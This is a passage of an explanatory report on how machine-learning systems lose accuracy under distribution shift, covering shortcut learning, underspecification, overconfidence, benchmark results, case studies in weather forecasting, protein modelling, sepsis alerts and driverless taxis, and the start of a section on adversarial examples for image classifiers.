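- S is the old setting, or source, and T is the new one, or target.
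- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates in the two settings.
- d(S, T) measures how different the inputs are. Take two rules from H, the set of all rules that training could have produced, and compare how often they disagree with each other in the old setting and in the new one. Half of d is the largest such difference for any pair of rules in H.
- λ is the error of the best shared rule. It is the smallest total, old error plus new error, that any one rule in H can achieve.

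To prove the bound, let h* be the best shared rule. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most the error of h* plus their rate of disagreement. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d higher in the new setting than in the old one. In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. The published theorem adds a term to account for estimating d from a limited sample.

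Suppose a classifier has 5% error in the old setting, λ is 4%, and some pair of rules disagrees on 10% of old inputs but 40% of new ones. The bound is then 5% + 30% + 4% = 39%. The true error might still be 5%, but a regulator could not use this bound to confirm that it was below 6%.

The bound is often this loose for two reasons. First, d depends on the worst pair of rules in H, including rules that training would be very unlikely to produce. Modern neural networks are so flexible that some pair of rules will probably agree on nearly all old inputs and disagree on nearly all new ones. Half of d is then close to 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

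The other problem is λ, which nobody can estimate without correct answers from the new setting. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who had enough of those answers would not need to adapt an old classifier. A developer also cannot assume that λ is small because the inputs look the same. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that adaptation can fail even when the difference between the inputs is zero. Concept drift is an example. Suppose a program judges whether a house is worth more than £300,000, and prices then double. The houses are unchanged, so d is zero, but no single rule is right both before and after.

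Ben-David and colleagues tested the ideas on Amazon reviews, using a classifier to label each review positive or negative. Reviews of books and of clothes use different words, but a rule based on generally positive and negative words should work for both. To estimate the distance between two product categories, they trained a second classifier to predict which category a review came from. If it does poorly, the categories are close. For classifiers trained on reviews of books or DVDs and then used on reviews of clothes, the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. They did not expect meaningful numbers from so little data.

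However, the estimated distance correlated well with the accuracy that classifiers lost when moved to a new setting, so it can help in choosing between sources of training data, even though it can't guarantee that a classifier will work well once deployed. The theory also implies that, with values close to those of the review data, once there are about 3,130 labelled examples from the new setting, adding examples from the old one makes the error bound worse, even if their number is unlimited.

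### Shortcuts

The bound treats a classifier as a black box, so it can't explain why a particular model fails. That requires knowing which features of the input the model relies on. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on tests from the training distribution but fails on data from elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes. A rule based on shape would have fit the training pictures equally well, and the two rules would give the same answers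 on any test with the same layout.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token that staff placed in the picture. Some hospitals had much higher rates of pneumonia than others, so the system could predict pneumonia fairly well while using little information about the patients' lungs.

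Training favours rules based on superficial cues when those cues predict the right answer more often than the real signal does. Suppose two possible answers are equally common, and in the training data a superficial cue matches the right answer 95% of the time while the real signal matches it 85% of the time.

| Rule the model learns | Accuracy in training and on the usual test | Accuracy once the cue is random | Accuracy if the cue is reversed |
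|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cue | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Follow the real signal | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Combining the cue and the signal does not improve accuracy on the training distribution if the two make their errors independently. The cue is right more often, so the best rule is to follow it whenever they conflict, which is the same as always following it. Perfect training would therefore produce the model that falls to chance, and a developer who compared test scores would choose it over the sound one.

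*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives one example of what it calls a structural failure, a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn marks around the lesions they thought were cancerous, so the ink reflected some of their judgement, perhaps based on information that was not in the picture. The most accurate model for those pictures had to use the ink, which would be missing if the model were used before a doctor had examined the patient.

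A network can rely too heavily on a feature even when another feature predicts the answer better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates how well a feature predicts the answer from how easy it is to extract, or its "availability". In one test on artificial data, a core feature was right 90% of the time and a shortcut was right 85% of the time, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong in the input. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would. This bias was larger in deeper networks and relatively small in purely linear models. An image network had the same bias when the shortcut was a larger shape in the picture. This may explain why image classifiers so often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

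*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a simple problem in which the right answer depends on whether exactly one of two input features is on. Neither feature is useful alone, but the data also contain a simpler cue that correlates with the answer. The paper proves that when a two-layer network is trained on this problem with the standard method, the cue competes with the real signal and eventually suppresses it. The proof covers only this artificial problem, but it counts against the idea that a network always learns the real signal too and merely gives it too little weight.

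*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) adds that the failure arises across a network's layers, so there is no single place to repair. Early layers contribute to the failure mostly by encoding the shortcut cue, and later ones mostly by losing the core feature. The balance varies with the data and the type of network.

According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field also still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". For example, a classifier that finds cows by looking for grass is adequate for a farmer whose cows never leave the pasture. This makes it hard to certify a model as free of shortcuts without knowing where people will use it.

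Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by the smell of its paint. The rats had appeared to be using subtle differences in colour, which was odd because rats have poor colour vision.

### Equal test scores, different models

Shortcuts don't fully explain these failures, because two models trained on the same data with the same method often fail in different ways. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could produce many different models with equally good test scores. Which one a developer gets depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the starting parameters.

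A standard model of epidemics can fit the same early data with different settings and then predict very different outcomes. Let β be the rate at which each infected person passes on the disease at the start, and D the number of days for which people stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so a forecaster can estimate only this difference from early data. The rate is 0.25 both when β = 0.5 and D = 4 and when β = 0.3 and D = 20. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but the share of the population infected at the peak is about 15% in the first and about 53% in the second. Fitting the early data more carefully would not show which is right, so the forecaster needs a different kind of evidence, such as a study of how long patients remain infectious.

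Neural networks have millions of parameters, which can fit the same data in many different ways. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices. On the usual test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's score on the usual test was of little use in predicting its score on the pixelated pictures.

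They found a similar problem in a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The relationship between confidence and accuracy was nearly identical in two copies of the system for the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different for a fifth type. A hospital with that camera could not have chosen the better copy from the standard test results.

In a structural failure, the sound model scores lower on the test, so the developer has to change the data or accept the lower score. When the process is underspecified, there may be a sound model that scores just as well, but the developer needs additional tests to find it. The two problems can occur together, since copies of a model can pick up different shortcuts.

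Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted one speech recognition model six times from identical parameters, changing only the random seed. On new recordings of clear audiobook readings, the kind used in training, the share of words the copies got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points. On a more varied public collection of speech, it varied by 8.57 points, and the copy with the best audiobook score did worst. Turning off another source of randomness in training left most of the variation, which suggests that much of it came from the order of the training examples.

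Ginjala and colleagues also found that collecting more data, the usual advice, did not always help. The copies differed more in how unequally they treated different groups of speakers when the clear recordings increased from 100 hours to 460. They differed less on most measures when the data increased to 960 hours and included more difficult speech. Variety may matter more than volume, although a direct test of that was inconclusive with only six copies.

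*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that comparisons of medical imaging models set the standard of evidence too low when they ignore the random seed used in training. If copies of one model trained with different seeds can differ significantly, then a difference between single copies of two models is weak evidence that one design is better.

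### Why the system usually gives no warning

These failures would be less dangerous if a model's confidence fell whenever its accuracy did. Users treat the highest probability a classifier gives to any label as its confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 60% of the predictions it makes with 60% confidence are right, for example.

But confidence is also an output, and training fits it to the same distribution. The model that followed a cue with 95% accuracy has, if well calibrated, learned to report 95% confidence. When the cue becomes random, it is still visible in every input, so the model continues to report 95% confidence while being right half the time. Similarly, the disease detector would still report a 67% probability of disease with each alarm after the true figure had fallen to 15%. Developers can recalibrate a model after training, but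 *Expectation Consistency Loss* explains that the usual methods also assume an unchanged distribution and often deteriorate badly when it changes.

A classifier can also be confident about an input that belongs to none of its known labels. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, consider a classifier that knows only cats and dogs and receives a picture of an aeroplane. Its two probabilities must add up to one, so if the aeroplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may be very confident. Its confidence measures how clearly the input favours one known label over the others, not whether the input resembles anything in the training data. A familiar photograph of a cat and a dog together might well get a lower confidence score than the aeroplane.

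Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. At that threshold, methods based on the model's uncertainty also accepted, on average, over 60% of unfamiliar pictures. Checking the model's internal features instead is not dependable either. Training one network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks did not require it to learn what separates cats from dogs, so its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats.

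Adding an "anything else" label helps only if the developer can guess what kinds of inputs the system will meet. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The model correctly labeled bottles and cans "anything else" but was unreliable on hamsters and mice.

A classifier can mislabel an unfamiliar variety of a category it knows with little drop in confidence. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained classifiers on broad categories such as "dog" while leaving out some of the varieties in each. For one standard network, accuracy was 91% on familiar varieties and 61% on unfamiliar ones, but average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%. For the same loss of accuracy, blur, noise and similar distortions lowered confidence by 17.3 points on average, compared with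 9.9 for unfamiliar varieties.

*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) links overconfidence to shortcuts. In its account, networks often use fine visual patterns as shortcuts, and these patterns, which lead them to very confident predictions, are mostly what shifts alter. This explanation may fit changes in image quality better than it fits Su and colleagues' unfamiliar varieties, which are shown in ordinary, clear photographs.

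Su and colleagues found that variety in the training data reduced overconfidence, which was worst in categories with few varieties and largely absent for dogs, of which the training data had 117 kinds. Recalibration on familiar varieties helped much less. It reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on unfamiliar varieties from 21.7 points to 17.8, while the gap on familiar ones was only 1.4. A correction fitted to the unfamiliar pictures would have closed most of the gap, but a user would have to know which pictures were unfamiliar to apply it. The model's confidence was not a reliable way to tell. A confidence threshold that flagged 5% of familiar pictures identified at most 16% of unfamiliar ones.

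Newer models appear less prone to this. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current-generation image models tend to be underconfident on familiar data and stay much better calibrated under shift than older networks, which become extremely overconfident. Su and colleagues likewise found that starting from a network with broader prior training reduced the gap by about a third. But part of the newer models' advantage comes from their initial underconfidence, which offsets the rise in confidence relative to accuracy that shift still causes. A user may therefore get a roughly correct average confidence across a batch of unfamiliar inputs and still not know which answers are wrong.

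## How much performance is lost when conditions change or inputs are distorted?

The clearest measurements come from image classification, where researchers can change the pictures and keep everything else the same. Failures in real-world use are harder to interpret because the inputs, the users and the definition of a right answer may all change at once.

### ImageNet-C: the same pictures, distorted

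ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels such as "goldfish" or "throne". Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a harder version of its test by distorting the test photographs with software. ImageNet-C has 15 kinds of corruption in four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, which appears in dim light; shot noise, which comes from the graininess of light itself; and impulse noise, in which stray pixels take the wrong colour.
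- **Blur:** poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera, and a camera rushing towards its subject.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- **Digital:** changes in contrast, local stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 distorted versions of the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network performs on distortions it was not trained on.

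Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of error rates would depend mostly on the hardest corruptions. The score corrects for this by comparing each network with AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012. For a corruption c:

Corruption error(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ A(s, c), each summed over the severities s = 1 to 5

- E(s, c) is the error rate of the network under test on corruption c at severity s.
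- A(s, c) is AlexNet's error rate on the same pictures.

The mean corruption error is a network's error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions and expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. A score of 50 means that a network makes about half as many errors as AlexNet on distorted pictures, not that it gets half of the pictures wrong.

A network can get a good corruption error score just by being more accurate on all pictures. Suppose an old network mislabels 40% of clean pictures and 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% at the five severities of fog. A new one mislabels 20% of clean pictures and 35%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 85% of foggy ones. The new network's corruption error is 300/395, or 76%. But if we first subtract each network's clean error from its error at each severity, the ratio becomes 200/195, or 103%. The new network makes fewer errors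 at every severity, but fog reduces its accuracy slightly more on average than it reduces the old one's.

In the original results, ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, mislabelled 23.9% of clean pictures, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. Its mean corruption error was 76.7. After subtracting clean errors, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the newer generation of networks lost about as much accuracy on corrupted pictures as the older one, and perhaps slightly more.

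*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the benchmark has seven kinds of noise and blur but leaves out common problems such as blocked, shifted or rotated objects. Hendrycks and Dietterich cover some of these with a companion test, ImageNet-P, which counts how often a network changes its answer as a picture slides, tilts or rotates in tiny steps. They found existing networks surprisingly unstable.

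### ImageNet-V2: new pictures from the same recipe

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNet-V2, a test set of 10,000 new photographs. They followed the procedure used for ImageNet's original test set as closely as they could. They took pictures from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

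Every classifier did worse on the new test set, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The drop in another common measure, how often the correct label is among a network's five best guesses, was equivalent to about five years of progress.

Chance could not explain this, since a sample of 10,000 pictures is accurate to within about one point. A more plausible suspicion was that developers had spent nearly a decade tuning their networks to the old test. If so, the newest networks, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have gained the least on new pictures. But the results followed a line with the opposite slope:

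New accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Networks that scored higher on the old test also scored higher on the new one, with each extra point on the old test matched by slightly more than a point on the new one. The ranking of the networks hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures they had collected, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

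*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why the new pictures were harder. Recht's team had matched new pictures to old ones by the share of workers who agreed that a picture showed its label. With about ten workers per picture, this share is a noisy measurement. Unfiltered Flickr pictures are harder on average than ImageNet's, so a high-scoring Flickr picture is more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same score to be a hard one that scored well by chance. In a simple model with illustrative settings, using ten workers per picture produces a set that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like unfiltered Flickr.

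Engstrom and colleagues then showed each picture to 40 workers. Agreement averaged 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this difference, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

ImageNet-V2 is weaker evidence of brittleness than it first seemed, because most of the drop came from pictures that people also found less clear. The result is still a warning to anyone who buys a classifier based on its test score, since a careful team that tried to reproduce the test, and knew what to control for, got a score more than ten points lower.

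### The best recent image classifiers

*DINOv3* (2025) describes a network with seven billion parameters that learned from images without labels. To make an ImageNet classifier, the developers froze the network and trained only a simple final layer on ImageNet's labels. The table compares DINOv3 with its predecessor, DINOv2, and with the older networks.

| Classifier | Accuracy, original test | Accuracy, ImageNet-V2 | Points lost | ImageNet-C error |
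|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | – | – | 76.7 |
| Best on the original test in 2019 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | – |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 7.8 | 24.1 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 7.0 | 19.6 |

The 2019 trend line predicts 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet-V2 for a classifier with DINOv3's accuracy on the original ImageNet test. DINOv3 scores about 3.5 points higher, though a straight line is a crude guide so near the top of the scale. The change on distorted pictures is much larger. ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean pictures and about 77% as many on distorted ones. DINOv3 made about 27% as many errors as AlexNet on clean pictures and 20% as many on distorted ones, so progress since AlexNet is now greater on distorted pictures than on clean ones.

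Most classifiers in use are far smaller. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports an ImageNet-C score of 42.5 for a new design with 57 million parameters, and 42.6 for a rival with 99 million. Large changes of style remain hard even for the best networks. DINOv3 is 71.3% accurate on sketches of ImageNet's categories, about 17 points below its accuracy on the original photographs.

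### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Image tests can't easily show whether a network works on cases more extreme than any in its training data, because training images taken from the internet probably include some fog. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by removing storms from the training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it is missing from the record.

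Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, an AI weather model, and prepared five training sets from the weather of 1979 to 2015. The first was the full record. The second left out every moment with a tropical cyclone of about Category 3 or stronger anywhere in the world. The third kept the strong storms but left out the same number of moments, chosen at random. Of the last two, one left out strong storms only in the western Pacific and the other only in the North Atlantic. They trained five copies of the model on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

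The lower the air pressure at a storm's centre, the stronger the storm. In these data, Category 5 storms fall below 970 hectopascals (hPa), while the second training set contained nothing in the tropics below 988. Copies trained on the full record forecast the storms' development fairly well, though somewhat too weakly. The random deletions made little difference. Copies trained without strong tropical storms forecast the first day of strengthening with some skill, but the predicted strengthening then slowed sharply near 988 hPa, and the pressure barely fell below 980. When a forecast began with the storm already stronger than that, these copies predicted that it would weaken.

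The ordinary scores would not have revealed this failure, because the copies trained without strong storms were about as good as the others on global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, with no sign that the forecast was unreliable. The copies differed only in their training data, so the cause was clearly the model's inability to extrapolate.

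The model did better when its training data still included similar storms from other regions. It could apparently transfer what it had learned to a new region, but not to a new kind of storm. Copies trained without strong western Pacific storms still forecast strengthening there, and for 3 of the 13 test storms in that region they matched the copies trained on all the data. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressures are just as low. Those storms get their energy in a different way, and their winds follow pressure much less closely.

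FourCastNet gives a single forecast, while newer models give a range of possible ones. A single forecast can understate extremes. If a storm is equally likely to reach winds of 60 or 100 knots, a model trained to minimise its average squared error will forecast 80, so it will appear to miss the extreme even if it has learned that 100 is possible. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that many reported weaknesses of AI at extremes come from unsuitable comparisons of single forecasts. They found that AI models that forecast a range clearly beat the leading European physics-based system on record-breaking heat, in every region and at every lead time they considered.

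*Beyond the record* (2026) reaches a similar result for most of the weather variables it examined, even for values beyond local historical records. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds that even models that give single forecasts often provide more useful information about extremes than a physics-based model when compared on equal terms.

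These findings probably don't contradict Sun and colleagues. A temperature that breaks the record in one town may be ordinary somewhere else, so a model may have trained on many similar cases. But Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical storms worldwide from the training data. The newer results make it hard to defend a general claim that AI fails beyond the historical record, but they don't show that a model could forecast a storm unlike any seen anywhere before.

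AI cyclone forecasts also have weaknesses that average scores don't show. Chalumeau and Renard found that two leading AI models tended to underestimate a storm's peak winds, though they located the strongest winds more accurately than the physics-based system did. The reconstruction of past weather used to train the models also underestimates these winds, so the models may have learned part of the error from their data. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) finds that Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model, predicted storm tracks better than physics-based models overall but worse for the rare storms that turn suddenly.

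Google DeepMind's narrow cyclone model has held up in use. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that the model has run live since June 2025 and predicts intensity better than specialised regional models, which earlier global AI systems could not do.

### Protein pockets that should no longer bind

AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor to the protein model described earlier, also predicts how a protein and a small molecule fit together. Drug designers care about this because most drugs are small molecules that work by sitting in a protein's pocket. In a 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill of the University of Basel tested whether AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems had learned the physics of this fit.

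Researchers took a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy, and changed the amino acids lining its binding pocket. In one version they replaced them all with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In another they used phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that fills the pocket. ATP should no longer have bound there in either version, but the AI systems still tended to place it in its original position, sometimes with atoms overlapping in physically impossible ways.

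The fault here was in the models, and outside researchers found it by asking questions that ordinary tests omit. The models were most likely using a shortcut. They could get natural examples right by recognising the protein's family, and the rest of this protein still resembled many known proteins that bind ATP.

However, the test is a limited measure of practical harm. The researchers judged the predictions against physical principles and did not make the altered proteins in a laboratory. The systems also produce an arrangement for any molecule they receive, so they have no direct way to indicate that it doesn't bind. The result matters most for predicting how a mutation affects a drug, and much less for studying an ordinary protein from a familiar family.

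### A sepsis alarm in new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the first version was a regression model with fixed coefficients, so every hospital used the same formula.

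Sepsis prediction models are usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. A University of Michigan team tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

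Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and not what doctors need to know. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so this input can improve a model's score while making its warnings less useful.

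The model also performed unreliably in new settings. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that AUCs in outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. So the failure came partly from the model, partly from the target Epic had given it, and partly from hospitals switching it on without checking it locally.

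Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, and it was better at every site. To compare sites, they set each threshold so that the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases.

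| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to trigger an alarm | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The variation is large even after local tuning. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many of the patients it now catches. The model did worse at the two sites that were single specialist centres, where patients were more complex and more often developed sepsis late in their stay. At every site, at least 74% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

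The figures also slightly overstate the model's performance. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

Wong and colleagues also warn that a model can cause its own drift. An alarm may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis depends on those orders. The alarm could then appear more accurate because it had changed the doctors' behaviour. Sepsis rates at the four sites stayed close to their historical levels, which makes a large effect less likely. However, the researchers say there is no standard way to deal with the problem.

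Every site tuned the second version before using it, so the study can't separate the benefit of tuning from the benefit of the new design. Adoption of the second version has also been slow. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Driverless taxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

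Waymo said a few days later that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests came all at once and created a backlog, and cars waiting for a response blocked the streets.

If that account is right, the driving software mostly coped with the change, but the support system around it did not. Suppose, for example, that the staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive one. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 15 a minute, the queue grows by five a minute, and after an hour 300 cars are waiting. Testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal this problem, because it arises only when many cars meet the same rare condition at the same time.

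Human drivers also struggle at intersections where the traffic lights are out, but they don't all wait for confirmation from the same office. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, and would revise its confirmation rules, written when its fleet was much smaller. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the service, said it was looking into the incident.

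### What reduces the loss

The most dependable remedy is training data that covers more of the conditions a system will meet. *DINOv2* (2023) reports ImageNet-C scores, where lower is better, of 61.4 and 56.6 for two networks trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories, and 43.9 for one trained on a larger version with about 22,000 categories. The networks also differ in design, so the data may not explain the whole gap. A small version of DINOv2 still scored 54.4 after training on 142 million images, which suggests that a network also needs enough capacity to use the variety.

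Training on a wider range of data may help by making unfamiliar cases familiar. That is enough for a user who only wants the system to read a foggy sign. But it gives less reason to expect success on a distortion that the wider data also lacks, just as FourCastNet gained nothing from training on strong storms of a different kind from those it had to forecast.

Data augmentation is an easier way to get variety. Developers make altered copies of their training pictures, for example by cropping or mirroring them, and keep the original labels. The network then learns that these changes don't affect the answer. But what it learns can be very specific. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which training on one type of blur did not carry over to other types, and training on several types slightly reduced performance.

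Mixing many random alterations works better. AugMix, introduced by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2020, applies several random chains of simple operations to a picture and blends the results. It also trains the network to give similar answers for different blends of the same picture. In their tests, it improved ResNet-50's ImageNet-C score from 80.6 to 68.4 (lower is better), even though the operations used in training exclude the benchmark's own corruptions. This gain is useful but much smaller than the improvement from today's largest networks and datasets.

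Augmentation takes place before anyone uses the system, while test-time adaptation adjusts the system during use, without correct answers to learn from. One common method changes some of the system's parameters to make its predictions on new pictures more confident, on the assumption that confident predictions are good ones. This tends to help if most of the initial predictions are right, but it reinforces the mistakes if most are wrong.

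*Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) shows both effects. They tested adaptation on CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on distorted ImageNet pictures without adaptation, with TENT, an older confidence-based method, and with their own method. Their method first realigns the model's representation of the pictures with that of the descriptions, and discards features irrelevant to the labels.

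| Distortion | No adaptation | TENT | Zeng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 11.1% | 5.2% | 21.2% |
| Contrast | 17.3% | 22.5% | 29.7% |
| Brightness | 54.1% | 54.3% | 57.0% |
| Average of all 15 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 32.2% |

TENT halved CLIP's accuracy on noisy images, where CLIP was already wrong nearly 90% of the time, but improved it on images with altered contrast. The newer method improved accuracy in all three cases. On a simpler dataset of small images in ten categories, where CLIP's initial predictions were more accurate, the newer method raised average accuracy from 61.2% to 76.3%.

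In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues compared more than 20 adaptation methods under the same conditions. CLIP's accuracy was 66.7% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 25.5% on corrupted ones. The best method raised accuracy on corrupted pictures to 30.9%, recovering about an eighth of the loss, while two methods reduced it to below 5%. On milder changes, such as new photographs, drawings and sketches, the best method raised average accuracy from 57.2% to 63.0%. No approach was best for every kind of shift.

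Huang and colleagues also found that more intensive adaptation helped little. Increasing the adjustment steps from one to 20 raised one method's accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took 15 times as long. Giving the method more altered views of each picture, and discarding those on which the model had low confidence, helped about as much. Methods that carried their adjustments over from one picture to the next collapsed unless the researchers reset them periodically.

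One way to avoid such a collapse is to adapt the system to each picture separately. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (Modi, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small helper network on a single picture, then resets it before the next. The paper reports a 9.8% improvement in CLIP's accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet. Resetting stops errors from accumulating, but it also means the system retains nothing it learned from earlier pictures taken in the same conditions.

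## Why can small deliberate changes make an accurate system err?

Fog, new cameras and unusual storms cause errors by accident, but people can also cause them on purpose. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a system err. A change too small to see can make an image classifier give the wrong answer on an image it had classified correctly and with high confidence.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a computer to search for tiny changes to photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly, so that it would give a wrong label of their choice. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in one set "ostrich". The average change was about 0.65% of the brightness range, or less than two of the 255 steps in a digital image. They found such a change for every picture they tried,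 in every network they studied.

They also compared deliberate changes with random ones on handwritten digits. Random noise made the digits hard for people to read, but about half of the classifications were still right. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large made every classification wrong.

### Small changes that add up

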